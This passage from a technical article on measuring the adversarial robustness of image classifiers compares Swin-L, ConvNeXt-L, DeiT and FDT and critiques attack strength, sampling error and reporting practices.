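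Accuracy under attack can also vary much more between training runs than clean accuracy does. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) trained an undefended transformer three times with different initial weights. Its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Its accuracy under APGD averaged 22.0% with a standard deviation of 5.65 points, so a single run could have been misleading.

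### Unequal clean accuracy

Robust accuracy over all images is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{share kept under attack}$$

Two models can have nearly the same robust accuracy even though one loses a larger share of its correct classifications under attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists an adversarially trained Swin-B with 74.66% clean and 38.30% robust accuracy, and a WideResNet-50-2 with 68.46% and 38.14%. Of the images each model classifies correctly without an attack, the CNN still classifies 55.7% correctly under attack, and the transformer only 51.3%.

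The share of its accuracy that a model keeps under attack is not the better measure, because it can favor the worse model. Suppose model A classifies 80% of images correctly before an attack and 40% after it, so it keeps half. Model B makes the same predictions, except that it misclassifies another 10% of the images even before the attack, all of which A loses under attack. B's scores are 70% and 40%, so it keeps 57%. B therefore looks more robust by this measure, although it gets no image right that A gets wrong.

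The share of initially correct images that a model still classifies correctly under attack is misleading here because it scores each model on a different set of images. An evaluator can avoid this by using only images that both models initially classified correctly, but that excludes images only the more accurate model can recognize. For deployment, accuracy under attack over all images matters most, because an error affects the user whether or not the attack caused it. For comparing architectures, reporting both measures helps show how much of a lead comes from clean accuracy.

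Clean and robust accuracy should be measured on the same images. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set and robust accuracy on 1,000 images, so dividing one by the other adds a small sampling error.

### What another group needs to repeat the test

To repeat a comparison, another research group needs the following:

- The exact weight files, with each model's parameters, FLOPs, input resolution and normalization constants.
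- The training recipe, all the training and pre-training data, and the number of training runs, with every run's score and not just the best.
- The norm and radius of the perturbation budget, the pixel scale, and whether the attack comes before or after resizing.
- The loss, step count, step size, starting point and number of restarts for each attack, along with the software version.
- The settings tried for each model, the rule for stopping the search, and the computation used.
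- The results of a stronger attack on every model, with separate scores for its parts.
- A list of the test images and how the evaluator chose them.
- A file with one row per image that records whether each model was correct before the attack and after each attack.

The last item takes up very little space and lets readers run McNemar's test, calculate accuracy on any subset and combine the results of several attacks.

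The step size is easy to leave out, but readers need it to check how far the attack could move a pixel. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report running PGD for 20 steps of 1/255 at a budget of 8/255. The travel ratio, which is the total length of the steps divided by the budget, is therefore 2.5, enough to cross the whole permitted range. But undefended models of both kinds fell to 0.0% accuracy, so the results cannot rank them at that budget, even though the attack is well described.

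### An audit of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes the comparison that was missing from the RobustBench results in the previous section, a Swin-L against a ConvNeXt-L. The paper uses adversarially trained classifiers to synthesize images for a study of categorization, so ranking the architectures is not its main purpose. These are three of its four models, with accuracies in percent:

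| Measure | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-L | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 196.5 | 197.8 | 44.5 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 79.7 | 78.8 | 71.0 |
| Accuracy under PGD-100 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 46.5 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 62.3 | 60.1 | 42.2 |

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L differ by less than 1% in parameter count, and their standard designs have almost equal FLOPs. ResNet-101 has less than a quarter as many parameters as either.

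Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, a smoothly falling learning rate and strong augmentation. ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule with SGD. It scored 20 points below Swin-L, but its size, training or older design could explain the gap, so the gap is not evidence that self-attention improves robustness.

*Perturbation budget.* The $L_\infty$ radius is 4/255, at which all three models are far from zero.

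*Attack strength.* AutoAttack lowers the PGD-100 scores of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L by 1.6 points each, so PGD shows no sign of being weaker against one than the other. It lowers ResNet-101's score by 4.3 points, so using PGD alone would have understated the gap between ResNet-101 and the other two.

Both attacks used the same 1,000 test images. Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points under AutoAttack, but the standard error is also about 2.2 points if we treat the scores as independent. The 95% interval for its lead then runs from about −2 to 6.5 points. McNemar's test could still show a clear difference if the two models disagreed on no more than about 125 images.

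The choice of images may have changed Swin-L's score by more than its lead. RobustBench gives 59.6% for what appears to be the same model on 5,000 images, 2.7 points lower than the score here. Sampling error could explain that difference.

*Training runs.* The researchers downloaded one trained copy of each network. Adversarially trained runs of ResNet-18 and ViT-S differ little, which suggests that using a single copy matters less than the number of images, but nobody has shown that runs differ as little for networks of this size.

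Under attack, Swin-L still correctly classifies 78.2% of the images it classified correctly before the attack, and ConvNeXt-L still correctly classifies 76.3%. Most of Swin-L's lead therefore remains after accounting for clean accuracy, but it is still within sampling error.

The two models are well matched and the attack is reasonably strong, but the result is too imprecise to show which model is more robust. It is good evidence against a very large gap between them. Attacking more images would narrow the interval without new training.

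### Repeated training with weak attacks

Akkaya and colleagues trained each model three times but used much weaker attacks. Although they compared two transformers, DeiT and their own FDT, the same checks apply. In each layer, FDT selects some of the tokens to process and passes the rest on unchanged. DeiT-S has 21.70 million parameters and FDT-S has 21.85 million. They trained both for 300 epochs with the same settings on 100 ImageNet classes, with a validation set of 5,000 images.

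The paper reports that FDT improves adversarial robustness by 27% in relative terms. Average accuracy under attack rises 7 points, from 26.3% for DeiT-S to 33.3% for FDT-S when it selects about half of its tokens. This average also includes a test with random noise, which is not an attack. Without that test, the averages are 22.3% for DeiT-S and 29.7% for FDT-S.

Averaging over twelve attacks is a larger problem because it gives weak attacks as much influence as strong ones, while an attacker would use whichever works best. At a radius of 8/255, MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the Basic Iterative Method, produces the lowest scores, 0.9% for DeiT-S and 3.1% for FDT-S. Under that attack, the gain is 2.2 points instead of 7.

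Three of the attacks used the same radius and ten steps each, but give very different pictures of the effect of size. The accuracies are in percent:

| Attack | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 16.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 1.1 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

DeiT-Ti, the smallest model, looks the most robust under APGD but the least robust under the other two attacks. APGD clearly failed on DeiT-Ti, since MI-FGSM fooled the model on nearly all the images within the same budget. Ten steps may have been too few for APGD to shrink its large initial step size.

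DeiT-Ti's score under APGD had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across the three runs, because the attack was weak in much the same way each time. Repeated training therefore could not have revealed that the attack was weak.

The attack labelled PGD had a different fault. Its five steps of 2 gray levels could move a pixel by at most 10 gray levels in total, but its budget was 0.1, or 25.5 gray levels. The travel ratio was therefore about 0.39, far below the 2 that a random start requires.

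FDT also makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to select each token, and gradients can't pass through that decision. The researchers trained the model with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through, but attacked the final model without it. FDT's scores rise as it selects fewer tokens. Its accuracy under MI-FGSM is 2.5% when it selects all of them and 16.6% at the strictest setting, which targets one in five. Discarding irrelevant parts of the image may make the network more robust, as the researchers propose, but the scores could also rise because the attack's gradients don't account for token selection. All twelve attacks rely on gradients, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A much better test would use the smooth approximation to compute the attack's gradients, or add a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.
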